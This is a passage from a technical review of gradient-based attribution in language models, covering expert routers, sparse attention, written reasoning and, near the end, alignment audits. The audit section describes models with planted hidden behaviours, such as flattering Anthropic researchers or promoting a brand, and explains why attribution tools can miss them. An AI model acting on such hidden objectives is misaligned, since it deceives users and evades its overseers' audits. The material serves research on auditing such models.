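Erasing one example at a time generally worked best. Among the gradient methods, the size of the plain gradient usually did best, and IG did worst on all six tasks. Ye and colleagues suggest that the points on IG's path from a blank prompt to the real one no longer describe the same task. Some methods often failed even on the task of recalling a number by its key. Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models, but longer prompts didn't hurt them. With Gemma-2 2B, their accuracy held steady or rose as the number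 of examples grew from 10 to 100.

On the third-letter task with Gemma-2 2B, erasure ranked the decisive example first only 56.0% of the time and in the top two 58.2% of the time, because the model defaults to the third-letter rule. Without the decisive example, the model answered 98% of questions correctly when that rule was right and 0.5% when the odd-one-out rule was right. Removing the decisive example therefore changes nothing in about half the questions. A method that guessed on those questions and always ranked the decisive example first on the rest would score 55% and 60%, close to erasure's results.

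This makes the gradient results harder to interpret. If the model would have given the same answer without the example, removing the example has no effect, and a low attribution is correct. A fairer test would use only questions where removing the example changes the answer.

In the erasure test, Ye and colleagues also kept every other token in its original position by blocking attention to the erased tokens and leaving a gap where they had been. All the methods they tested were more accurate when the decisive example was in certain positions, but those positions differed between tasks and methods.

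Written reasoning made the decisive example even harder to find. When Gemma-2 27B reasoned step by step before answering a task about adding or multiplying, erasure ranked the decisive example first only 11.3% of the time, and the plain gradient did so 12.4% of the time. Erasure assigned 82% of its total score to the reasoning text. The reasoning may already contain the final answer by the time the model writes it, which would leave the examples with little further effect at that step.

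### Circuits that keep positions apart

Ye and colleagues added up token scores within each example. Methods for finding circuits often add up a component's scores over the whole prompt, which can hide what the component does at one position. A connection that scores 100 at one position and −95 at another has a total of 5, so it ranks below a connection that scores 1 at each of ten positions.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measures both errors for edge attribution patching on John-and-Mary-style prompts in GPT-2 Small. Letting opposite signs cancel changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, whereas using different subsets of the prompts changed only 3.9%. Ranking by the sum of absolute scores instead of the largest single score changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between subsets.

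Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) scores each connection separately at each position, including connections that carry information from one position to another. To score a connection between positions, PEAP replaces one query, key or value vector with the corresponding vector from another prompt, recomputes the head's output exactly, and multiplies the change in that output by the gradient after the head. Like AtP\*, it therefore avoids the error from a saturated softmax within that head.

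Prompts of different lengths don't line up token by token, so Haklay and colleagues divide them into labelled spans. In "The war lasted from 1741 to 17", "war" is the subject, and "Black Plague" would occupy the same span in another prompt. A language model can write and apply these labels, and it did better when it also received a mask of important tokens, which they computed with gradient × input. That mask could miss a token that matters only for routing, but two other methods, one of which patched each token directly, led to very similar spans.

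They tested PEAP on the name task, on choosing a later year, and on sentences where gender stereotypes lead the model to the wrong person. For both GPT-2 Small and Llama-3 8B, they used 500 prompts to find each circuit and 500 to evaluate it. The position-aware circuits reproduced the model's answers with far fewer connections, and with orders of magnitude fewer on the year task. Part of this reduction comes from how connections are counted. An ordinary circuit must include a connection at every position, so a connection needed at only one position in a twelve-token prompt counts twelve times.

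PEAP shows *where* a component matters, but it gives no score to position itself. Two prompts with the same layout have no difference in position to patch, as in the Tracr circuit described earlier. Spans must also come in the same order in every prompt, so Haklay and colleagues had to split the prompts by whether the right name came first or second and analyse each group separately.

### Looking up an item by its order

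Models also compute positions of their own, such as "the second person mentioned". Unlike a position encoding, this information is part of the activations, so patching can change it.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used patching to separate three ways of retrieving an item. One prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The other states that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. They copied the activations at the last token from the second prompt into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. The new answer indicates what those activations contained:

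- "Jam" means that they specified the second item in the list (the *positional* mechanism).
- "Ale" means that they specified whatever belongs to Ann (the *lexical* mechanism).
- "Pie" means that they pointed directly at the answer (the *reflexive* mechanism).

Nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights used a mixture of all three mechanisms. In lists of 20 items, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and the end, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour and often led to a neighbouring item instead of the correct one.

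They then built a simple formula to predict Gemma-2 2B's probabilities for the 20 items after patching. With all three mechanisms, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that always chose the exact position scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 scored by giving every item the same probability. Removing the positional mechanism from the full formula lowered the similarity to about 0.67, so position matters but doesn't determine the answer alone.

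*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) proposes that a model finds a stated fact by its order of mention. It averages the change in activations when the question switches from one person to another to get an "ordinal vector". If the proposal is right, this vector should stay the same for new names and flip when the facts come in reverse order.

In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms select the same item, so both a single-component patch and a gradient can miss a positional signal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues avoid this by using prompts in which the mechanisms select different items. These prompts would also make a good test for gradient attributions. A method that captures positional lookup should predict, without rerunning the model, how much the copied activations raise the score for "jam".

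## Hard selection: expert routers, sparse attention and sampled tokens

Some choices in language models leave the unselected options out of the calculation, whereas a softmax gives every option some weight. Many models run only a few of a layer's components for each token, some use only part of the preceding text, and all generate text by picking one token at a time from a large vocabulary.

### The gradient of an expert router

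In a *mixture of experts* (MoE), a layer has many small MLPs, called experts, in place of one large one. A *router* computes a score $z_i$ for each expert from the token's vector $h$, and the layer runs only the set $S$ of $k$ experts with the highest scores. This saves compute because the other experts never run. The layer outputs

$$y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\,E_i(h), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{z_j}},$$

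where $E_i(h)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ is its weight, or *gate*.

The scores determine both the set and the gates. *ProbMoE* (2026) separates these two roles by writing the output as a sum over all possible sets, each multiplied by an indicator that is 1 for the set with the top scores and 0 for the others. The derivative then has one term for the gates and another for the indicator. The indicator is a step function, so its term is zero except at a tie, where it is undefined. Ordinary backpropagation leaves it out. *Router Drift Control* (2026) derives what remains:

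$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\,\big(E_j(h) - y\big) & \text{if } j \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The derivative with respect to the score of an expert outside $S$ is zero, whatever that expert would have contributed. If $k = 1$, the only gate is always 1 and $y = E_j(h)$, so the derivative with respect to the chosen expert's score is zero too.

Some routers compute the softmax over all experts before selecting a few, and don't rescale the gates afterward. An unchosen expert's score then has a nonzero derivative, because raising that score shrinks the gates of the chosen experts. But the derivative doesn't depend on the unchosen expert's output.

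Suppose two experts have scores of 2.0 and 1.9. When the first runs with a gate of 1 it adds 1 to the model's output, and the second subtracts 1. A patch lowers the first score by 0.2, which reverses the ranking:

| Router | Output before | Output after | True change | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best expert only, gate rescaled to 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Best expert only, softmax over both | 0.525 | −0.525 | −1.05 | −0.05 |
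| Both experts | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The gradient is accurate when the layer runs both experts, but not when it selects only one. In the second row, the derivative with respect to the second expert's score is −0.25. It would still be −0.25 if the second expert added 1 instead of subtracting 1, even though the patch would then leave the output unchanged.

Unlike a saturated softmax, expert routing can cause a large error when two options nearly tie, because even a tiny patch can switch experts.

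The jump is usually smaller when a layer runs more experts. At the point where another expert replaces the lowest-ranked chosen one, the two have equal scores, so the new expert gets the same gate value. The smallest of $k$ gate values can't exceed $1/k$, so with eight experts running, a single swap replaces at most an eighth of the mixture.

*Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) measured how much such swaps change a layer's output. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, to compare two selections of experts on the same input. The experts swapped in and those swapped out had nearly unrelated outputs, with an average similarity of at most 0.10 even for the closest pair, but the two complete mixtures had an average similarity of 0.90 to 0.98. Random selections with the same overlap and gates scored only 0.11 to 0.15 lower,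 so much of the similarity comes from the experts that both selections share. Cosine similarity also ignores the size of a vector, and a small difference can grow in later layers.

Some parts of a router affect only the selection. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes the router of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. The router adds a fixed bias to each expert's score to pick 16 of 896 experts, but computes the gates from the scores without the biases. The derivative of the output with respect to a bias is therefore always zero, even though changing the bias can change which experts are selected.

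The first few layers of the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) look up each token's experts in a fixed table indexed by the token's identity, rather than using scores. Replacing a word changes its experts as well as its embedding, but a gradient with respect to the embedding misses the change in experts. IG misses it too, because its path changes the embedding while the token's identity stays the same.

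### Replacing experts in Qwen and Gemma

*Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of gradient estimates on expert models. The researchers used two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B-it, which run eight experts per layer from pools of 256 and 128 respectively. For 158 multiple-choice questions, they replaced one active expert with an inactive one in up to three layers at the last token. They measured how this changed the logit difference between the reference answer and its strongest competitor (reference minus competitor).

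Replacing an expert changes the input to later layers, whose routers may then select different experts. When Xu and colleagues replaced experts in two or three layers at once, this happened in 91.5% of cases on Qwen and 83.5% on Gemma.

To apply gradient methods, they blended the original expert's output gradually into the replacement's. Let $f(t)$ be the model's output after a fraction $t$ of this change. If later routers switch experts at the points $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_J$, the total effect is

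$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt + \sum_{j=1}^{J}\big[f(\tau_j^+) - f(\tau_j^-)\big].$$

The brackets contain the jump at each switch, which extra gradient samples can't recover. The strongest baseline used the slope and the curvature at five points. Using 20 points instead only reduced its average error on Qwen from 0.05692 to 0.05691.

Xu and colleagues then ran the models with all later selections fixed, while the gates and everything else could still respond. On 24 of the questions, with 32 combinations of replacements each, the five-point method gave these results:

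| | Qwen, free routing | Qwen, fixed | Gemma, free routing | Gemma, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of true effect | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| Average error of estimate | 0.0553 | 0.0002 | 0.1215 | 0.0014 |
| Share of five largest effects found | 63.3% | 100% | 78.3% | 98.3% |

With fixed routing, the error almost disappeared, although the effects were still over 90% as large on average as under free routing. A replacement's effect under free routing differed from its effect under fixed routing by an average of 0.058 on Qwen and 0.123 on Gemma, nearly the same as the method's errors under free routing. The gradient therefore estimated very well what would have happened if no later expert selection had changed.

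Plain attribution patching found 54.2% of the five largest effects on Qwen and 62.5% on Gemma, compared with about 16% for random guessing. As a filter, it would have missed more than a third of the most influential combinations.

The repair works like AtP\*, which recomputes the softmax exactly and uses gradients for the rest. Xu and colleagues record the router scores and the outputs of all candidate experts, including inactive ones. They use gradients to estimate how each later score will shift, then apply the router's selection rule to the shifted scores. They then take the difference between the estimates with free and fixed routing and add it to a second-order gradient estimate. Compared with the five-point method, this reduced the average error by 60% to 63% on Qwen and by 22% to 47% on Gemma, depending on the question set. It found 79.2% of the five largest effects on Qwen and 83.3%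 on Gemma, though the gain on Gemma was about as large as its standard error.

For now, the method is more useful for diagnosis than as a practical tool. Estimating the effects of 32 combinations for one question on Qwen took about 112 seconds, while making the replacements and running the model took 2.3 seconds. The main experiments also used 32-bit arithmetic, and in earlier measurements with 16-bit numbers, the method reduced the error by only 6% on Qwen and 14% on Gemma.

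### Integrated gradients when the experts change

IG has the same problem on an expert model, because its path from the baseline to the input can cross many switches. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured the resulting failure of completeness on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model. The path ran from zero embeddings to the real prompt. The median gap between the sum of the attributions and the true change in output was 121% of that change with 50 steps and 47% with 200. When Nguyen fixed the selection to the experts used on the real prompt, the median gap fell to 37% and 17%, respectively.

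Jumps therefore explain much of the gap but perhaps not all of it. In a text-diffusion model used for comparison, which fills in masked words over several rounds, the discrete choices stay the same along the path. Its gap fell from 26% with 128 steps to 18% with 256.

Holding the selection fixed makes the scores add up better but, like freezing the attention weights, it gives a word no credit for its effect on the selection.

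An incomplete attribution can still rank input tokens usefully. Nguyen removed input tokens in order of their IG scores and found that the output fell faster than with random orders for 91% of the predicted tokens. The completeness gap was only weakly related to how well a ranking did. Beating random order is a low standard, though, and the test doesn't show whether IG found the tokens that determined the routing.

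As Nguyen also points out, the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers only complete methods, so it doesn't apply to IG on this model. But losing completeness doesn't make IG better at the tasks in the theorem.

### Why the router chose an expert

As with attention scores, an analyst can explain the router's scores directly, before the selection removes their gradient. If the router is linear, expert A's lead over expert B is

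$$z_A - z_B = (w_A - w_B)\cdot h,$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the router's weights for the two experts. The vector $h$ is a sum of contributions from earlier components, once we treat the normalisation factor as a constant, so the lead divides exactly among them.

Suppose three components contribute 0.5, 0.3 and −0.7 to A's lead over B, which totals 0.1. Removing either of the first two would switch the choice to B, because each contributes more than the total lead. Removing the third would increase the lead to 0.8. For a layer that runs several experts, the relevant lead is that of the lowest-scoring expert selected over the highest-scoring expert left out.

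*RouterInterp* (2026) treats the router's choice of expert as the output to explain. It breaks activations into features that are easier to interpret and approximates how removing each one would affect whether the router selects a given expert. It then uses the features with the largest effects to write a description of the expert.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tests what experts do when the router selects them. It uses a description of each expert to generate sentences with a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should make more likely. In "the elephant in the room", the second "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. The test covered 30 randomly chosen experts in OLMoE, with 20 sentences each, and measured each expert's direct contribution to the target's logit. The router almost never selected an expert on sentences written for other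 experts, and the expert contributed almost nothing to them. If an expert didn't run, its low attribution doesn't show that its output would have been unhelpful.

How often a model uses an expert is a poor substitute for testing that expert directly. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) intervened on experts in three models and compared the effects with statistics such as usage, activation size and routing weight. Across 60 combinations of statistic and layer, no statistic reliably predicted which experts mattered, and all the differences were below 0.23 standard deviations. Using each token's routing weight instead of an average revealed a signal in OLMoE's last expert layer, but it was also small, at 0.231.

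### Gradients designed for training

To train a router, developers also need a gradient for the selection, and they often substitute an artificial one. A *straight-through estimator* makes the hard choice in the forward pass but computes the backward pass as if no hard choice had been made. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) compares this with conventional training, in which only the chosen experts receive gradients. The straight-through version sends a gradient to every expert's routing weight.

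In the example with scores of 2.0 and 1.9, the straight-through gradient for the first score is 0.50, the same as if the layer had run both experts. If that score drops by 0.2, the gradient predicts that the output will change by −0.10, but in the layer with one rescaled gate it changes by −2. If the score rises by 0.2, the gradient predicts a change of 0.10, but the output doesn't change.

The *Gumbel-softmax* estimator introduces randomness. It adds noise of the form $-\ln(-\ln u_i)$ to each score, where $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With this noise, each expert has the highest score with exactly its softmax probability. The estimator then replaces the hard choice with a softmax of the noisy scores at a temperature $T$:

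$$w_i = \frac{e^{(z_i + \text{noise}_i)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(z_j + \text{noise}_j)/T}}$$

If the noisy scores are 2.3 and 3.0, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.33 and 0.67, and the first weight has a slope of 0.22 with respect to its own score. At a temperature of 0.1, the weights are 0.001 and 0.999, which is much closer to a discrete choice, but the slope is only 0.009.

A third approach samples an expert and rewards the router when the model's loss is low. *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing* (2023) describes several estimators of these kinds. *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients* (2026) samples whole sets of experts so that the estimated gradient is correct on average.

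These gradients can train a router well because training averages over a huge number of choices. If the router in the example picked an expert at random with softmax probabilities of 0.525 and 0.475, its average output would be 0.05. The slope of that average with respect to the first score is 0.50, exactly the straight-through value. But a deployed router normally picks the expert with the highest score, so on a given token this layer outputs either 1 or −1. A gradient that is correct for the average doesn't have to describe either output or how close the router came to choosing the other expert.

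### Selecting which tokens to read

In ordinary attention, each token compares itself with every earlier one, which takes a lot of compute in long texts. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model that first uses a small extra network, the *lightning indexer*, to select 2,048 earlier tokens. The main attention reads only those. The indexer's score for reading token $s$ from position $t$ is

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s),$$

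where $j$ runs over the indexer's heads. The weights $w_{t,j}$, like the queries $q_{t,j}$, come from the current token.

An expert router's scores usually determine the gate values as well as which experts are selected, so the scores of selected experts still have a gradient. The indexer's scores only determine which tokens are selected, and the main attention computes its own weights for those tokens. The derivative of the output with respect to an index score is therefore zero whether or not the token is selected, except at a tie.

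DeepSeek's training procedure also separates the indexer from the main model by detaching the indexer's input from the computational graph, the record of operations that backpropagation follows. It trains the indexer only on its own loss, which measures how far its scores differ from the main attention's weights, and trains the main model only on the language-modelling loss.

For the first 1,000 steps, DeepSeek trained the indexer alone to imitate full attention. It then turned on selection and trained both the indexer and the main model for 15,000 steps. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) and *LatentIndex* (2026) also train their selectors to imitate attention and keep that loss from changing the main model.

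The detached indexer still influences the answer through the tokens it selects. If an earlier component writes information that the indexer uses to find a token, an ordinary gradient from the answer gives that component no credit for the selection. Removing the detachment wouldn't help, because the top-2,048 selection would still block the gradient.

In practice, the gradient's error depends on which tokens enter or leave the selection. Since the indexer imitates attention, tokens near the cutoff should usually get little attention, so swapping two of them should barely change the output. But a patch can have a large effect if it brings in a token needed for the answer. Suppose a long document mentions a red box with a coin and a blue box with a key. If the question is about the red box, the indexer may leave out "key" in every layer. The gradient for "key" is then zero, although changing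 the question to ask about the blue box might bring "key" in and change the answer.

Short test prompts, such as John-and-Mary prompts, can't reveal this error. When the indexer has 2,048 or fewer tokens to choose from, it selects all of them, so its scores have no effect on the output.

Hard selection is common in the leading open-weight models of 2026. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes top-$k$ routing among many small experts as part of the most common design for large MoE models. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) gives details of the indexer in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes that model's successor. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on the Agent Arena leaderboard in November, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena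 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report. All four models in the table route tokens to experts:

| Model | Total weights | Weights active per token | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Gated sparse attention in some layers |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Indexer on compressed text |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | Indexer selects 512 entries in 21 layers |
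| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in a component called Engram | 8 billion when reading, 16 billion when writing | Indexer, with a shortlist for later layers |

### Tokens the model has already written

A model that reasons in writing makes a discrete choice at every token. It computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, picks one, and looks up that token's embedding as its next input. Backpropagation from the final answer can reach the embedding of an earlier written token, but it can't continue to the probabilities used to pick that token.

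The gradient can still reach the prompt through attention, but it measures the prompt's effect with every written token held fixed. Suppose that in a prompt Ann has 3 apples, buys 4 and then doubles her total, and the model writes "3 + 4 = 7" before answering 14. If we change the 3 to a 5 but keep the written 7, the answer may stay at 14. If the model writes its reasoning again, it should write 9 and answer 18. The ordinary gradient leaves out this effect of the prompt on the answer through the written tokens.

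Nguyen found that on short factual questions, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the IG attribution, compared with 25% for the question. Nguyen uses the term *self-attribution fallacy* for concluding from such scores that the prompt had little influence. The high scores on the earlier tokens may be correct for the next-token prediction, but they don't show what led the model to write those tokens.

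One remedy is to chain attributions. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, score how much each generated token depends on everything before it, using any existing attribution method. They set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest so that each token's incoming scores sum to 1. If $A_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s attribution that goes to token $j$, the total influence along all paths is

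$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}.$$

In the apple example, suppose the answer 14 gets 0.7 of its attribution from the written 7 and 0.3 from the instruction to double, and the 7 gets 0.5 from each number in the prompt. Chaining gives each number $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$, whereas a method that keeps only direct links to the prompt gives them zero.

Walker and Ewetz tested this on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights. They added irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems and measured the share of the relevant sentences that received roughly equal, substantial attribution. Averaged over the four models, chaining raised this share from 0.23 to 0.43 when the underlying method masked one sentence at a time, but only from 0.42 to 0.45 when it was IG. Chaining can't correct inaccurate scores for individual links, even when it restores a missing path.

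The rescaling also removes evidence against an answer, because it sets negative scores to zero, and it makes every token pass on a total influence of 1, even if grammar alone determined that token. Walker and Ewetz found that dropping either rule made the results worse. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies a similar idea to conversations. It uses attention to trace an answer back through the model's earlier turns until it reaches text the model didn't write, which worked better than tracing the answer in a single step.

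Resampling avoids gradients. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) cut off a model's reasoning before a given sentence and let the model continue 100 times. They kept the continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original and compared their final answers with those from 100 continuations that included the original sentence. A large difference between the two sets of answers means the sentence mattered.

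The experiment used a reasoning model with 14 billion weights on ten hard mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each. Resampling gave higher scores to sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt than to those that carried out a calculation. Calculations had the largest effect in a simpler test that forced the model to answer immediately after each sentence. The two results are compatible because a model that has decided to add 3 and 4 will probably reach 7 even if we remove its first attempt. Resampling therefore gives the calculation a low score, although the answer depends on its content.

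Resampling takes a lot of compute. The average solution had 144 sentences, so 100 continuations from each would require about 14,400 runs. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead keeps the written text and fits a causal model to the effects of altering earlier steps. Bogdan and colleagues also tried a faster method that blocks attention to one sentence and measures the change in the predictions for later ones. Its scores had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those from resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The two methods should disagree somewhat, because blocking attention measures a sentence's direct effect on text that is already there, while resampling also counts what the model would have written instead.

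## Auditing a model that makes discrete choices

An alignment audit looks for behaviours that a model's developer did not intend, such as treating some users differently from others. Auditors can rarely test every component exactly, so they may rank components by attribution and examine the highest-scoring ones. But a model can use a feature whose score is near zero, as the example of a model with two branches shows.

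### A model with two branches

Suppose a model rates drafts from 0 to 10. It gives most users an honest rating, but it gives a 9 to anyone who seems to work for a particular company. Let $x$ be the quality of the draft and $s$ the strength of the evidence, from 0 to 1, that the user works there:

$$f(x, s) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } s < 0.5 \\ 9 & \text{if } s \ge 0.5 \end{cases}$$

| User | Rating | Slope for quality | Slope for evidence | Change if the evidence switches |
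|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, draft of quality 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | +6 |
| Employee, draft of quality 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Outsider, draft of quality 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient describes only the branch that ran. For the outsiders, it correctly shows that the rating depends on the quality of the draft. For the employee, both slopes are zero, although the evidence raised the rating by 6.

If the switch is a steep ramp instead, such as a sigmoid of slope 20 centred at $s = 0.5$, the outsider with the poor draft has a slope of about 0.005 for the evidence, so the gradient predicts a change of 0.005 instead of 6. At $s = 0.5$, the slope is 30, which is easy to notice, but an auditor who doesn't know the condition doesn't know which inputs are near its boundary. IG can measure the ramp's effect only if its path crosses the boundary, so it needs a baseline from the other branch.

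*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) contains 56 language models with hidden behaviours. Those with the "Contextual Optimism" behaviour act much like this, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treating everyone else normally. An AI investigator that could only chat with these models rarely discovered the behaviour, and tools that read or alter the models' activations didn't help. Several of those tools took their activations from 50 generic prompts. If no user in those prompts claimed to work at Anthropic, the activations came only from the ordinary branch.

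A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation worked much better. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. With this tool, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test gradient attribution, but it would face the same difficulty on prompts from the ordinary branch.

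### What other evidence can establish

A low gradient score means only that a very small change to the feature would barely affect the output through the paths the method includes, or that the feature hardly differs from its baseline.

A large *finite effect* shows that a particular replacement matters on a particular prompt. A finite effect of zero is weaker evidence, because another prompt or replacement might give a different result. In the table, for example, switching the evidence has no effect for the outsider with the good draft, because both branches give a 9.

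The timing of a replacement matters too. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of Mistral and Qwen models with planted objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. Suppressing a feature associated with the objective reduced the objective's expression from 100% to 0%. But suppressing it only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at four times the strength. An auditor who tried only that intervention could have wrongly dismissed the feature.

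A *joint ablation* can reveal redundant evidence. Suppose either an email address or a job title is enough to trigger the high rating, and a user with a poor draft provides both. Removing either one leaves the rating at 9, but removing both lowers it to 3. The heads in Ye's sorting networks were similarly redundant. But Arora and colleagues point out that a complete account of $n$ components requires testing every combination, which takes $2^n$ runs (more than a billion for 30 components).

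A record of routing choices shows which branch ran. If a branch never ran in 10,000 test conversations, it contributed nothing to those answers, but the record doesn't show what it would do if it ran. If two prompts differ only in the user's employer and take different branches, the employer affected the choice, but the auditor still has to compare the outputs to find out whether the choice mattered. These records are easy to collect for the routers in mixture-of-experts models. In other models, an auditor may first have to find the components that make the choice.

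### A checking procedure

An auditor can combine these kinds of evidence to check a gradient ranking. The costs below are for one pair of prompts, after the initial attribution:

| Check | Extra cost | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Compare scores with exact patching on a sample | One run per component | Generally unreliable scores |
| Recompute the softmax for queries and keys | Less than two runs for all of them | Saturated attention |
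| Ablate groups as well as single parts | One run per group | Redundancy |
| Force alternative routes | One run per route | Effects of unselected options |
| Vary the baseline | One run per new reference prompt | Conditions that both prompts share |
| List the paths that the method leaves out | No runs | Parts that could not receive a score |

The sample should include randomly chosen components from the bottom of the ranking, drawn separately for queries, keys, values and neurons. If 300 random components from one group all have small effects, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the components in that group have large ones. This helps judge the method, but it doesn't show that every component has a small effect, since 1% of the neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B would be 27 million for a long prompt.

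AtP\*'s query-key correction for softmax takes so little compute that there is rarely a reason to omit it when scoring attention components. Earlier components still need separate checks.

Testing every pair of components soon becomes impractical. The 1,200 attention heads of GPT-2 XL form 719,400 pairs, each of which needs its own run. An auditor can instead ablate larger groups, such as heads with similar attention patterns, and then search within the groups that have large effects. Ablating a large group can also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the behaviour, so the auditor should compare the result with ablations of random groups of the same size.

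If a layer selects 8 of 256 experts for each token, an auditor can replace one selected expert with an unselected one in 1,984 ways per token. Experts that narrowly missed selection are a sensible place to start. But a rare condition could bring in an expert whose score is normally very low, so the auditor should also force the model to use routes recorded on very different prompts. Forcing a route shows what the model would do if it took that route, but not what would make it take that route.

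Researchers usually patch between two closely matched prompts to isolate one difference. If both prompts come from outsiders, patching can't reveal that the model treats employees differently. The auditor could add reference prompts that vary the user's identity, the date or whether the situation looks like a test. Attribution patching can reuse the gradient from the original prompt, so each new reference needs only one forward pass, while exact patches have to be rerun for each one.

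The audit should state whether the attribution method held attention or expert selection fixed, ignored position, or treated the model's written reasoning as given. If the method did any of these, a score of zero for something that acts only through an excluded path is not evidence about the model.

### Bounding what the ranking missed

Kramár and colleagues developed a diagnostic that applies their subsampling method to components that AtP\* ranked too low to check individually. The estimate for a component is the average effect of patching the random sets that contain it, $\bar{i}_+$, minus the average for the sets that don't, $\bar{i}_-$.

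The diagnostic then tests whether the component's true effect could be as large as some threshold $\theta$, using the statistic

$$t = \frac{\theta - |\bar{i}_+ - \bar{i}_-|}{\text{standard error}}.$$

A large value of $t$ is evidence that the effect is smaller than $\theta$. The final bound is the lowest threshold the test can rule out for every remaining component. The test assumes a large effect until the data show otherwise, whereas most statistical tests assume no effect. Too little data therefore produces a high bound instead of false reassurance.

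Suppose the difference is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.02. With 99% confidence, the component's effect is below about $0.05 + 2.33 \times 0.02 = 0.097$. Four times as many runs would halve the standard error, and if the difference stayed the same, the bound would fall to 0.073.

Kramár and colleagues demonstrated the diagnostic on components outside the top 1,024. In one case, the bound reached the effect of the largest missed component fairly early. In another, which used many prompt pairs, there was no large false negative, and the bound kept falling as they collected more data. In that second case, the diagnostic needed far fewer runs than patching the top 1,024 components on every pair. With 120 pairs, for example, that patching would take 122,880 runs.

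The bound applies to individual effects, so it can miss redundancy. Suppose patching either of two components alone does nothing, but patching both changes the output by 1. If each random set includes any given component with 5% probability, only 5% of the sets that contain the first component also contain the second. The diagnostic therefore estimates an effect of about 0.05 for each.

Rare inputs are a more serious problem for an audit. If a condition holds in one prompt out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of not including it. An audit needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including it even once. More data doesn't fully solve the problem, because the bound is on a component's average effect. If the condition changes the rating by 6 points in one prompt out of 10,000, the average change is 0.0006. A bound of 0.001 would then be correct but wouldn't rule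 out the hidden behaviour.

Kramár and colleagues found a few components that mattered only for a particular name, and note that averaging over prompts gives such components little importance. Their test also assumes that the measured effects are roughly normal, but a rare, large effect makes them very skewed. They suggest that a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the measurements, may be more reliable, though it can't recover a condition that never occurred in the data. An auditor who suspects a condition can restrict the diagnostic to prompts that meet it, which avoids the averaging problem but requires a good guess about the condition.

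### When small gradients looked like security

Researchers who study adversarial examples have made a similar mistake. An adversarial example is an input, such as an image, changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Attackers often find these changes by following the gradient, so a defence that makes the gradient useless can make the classifier look secure.

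Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients being useless to an attacker. Some of these included operations without a derivative, some added randomness, and others used computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

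One of these attacks uses the same idea as a straight-through estimator. It replaces the non-differentiable operation with a smooth approximation, but only in the backward pass. Using the approximation in the forward pass too made the attack much weaker or completely ineffective, perhaps because it was then targeting a different classifier.

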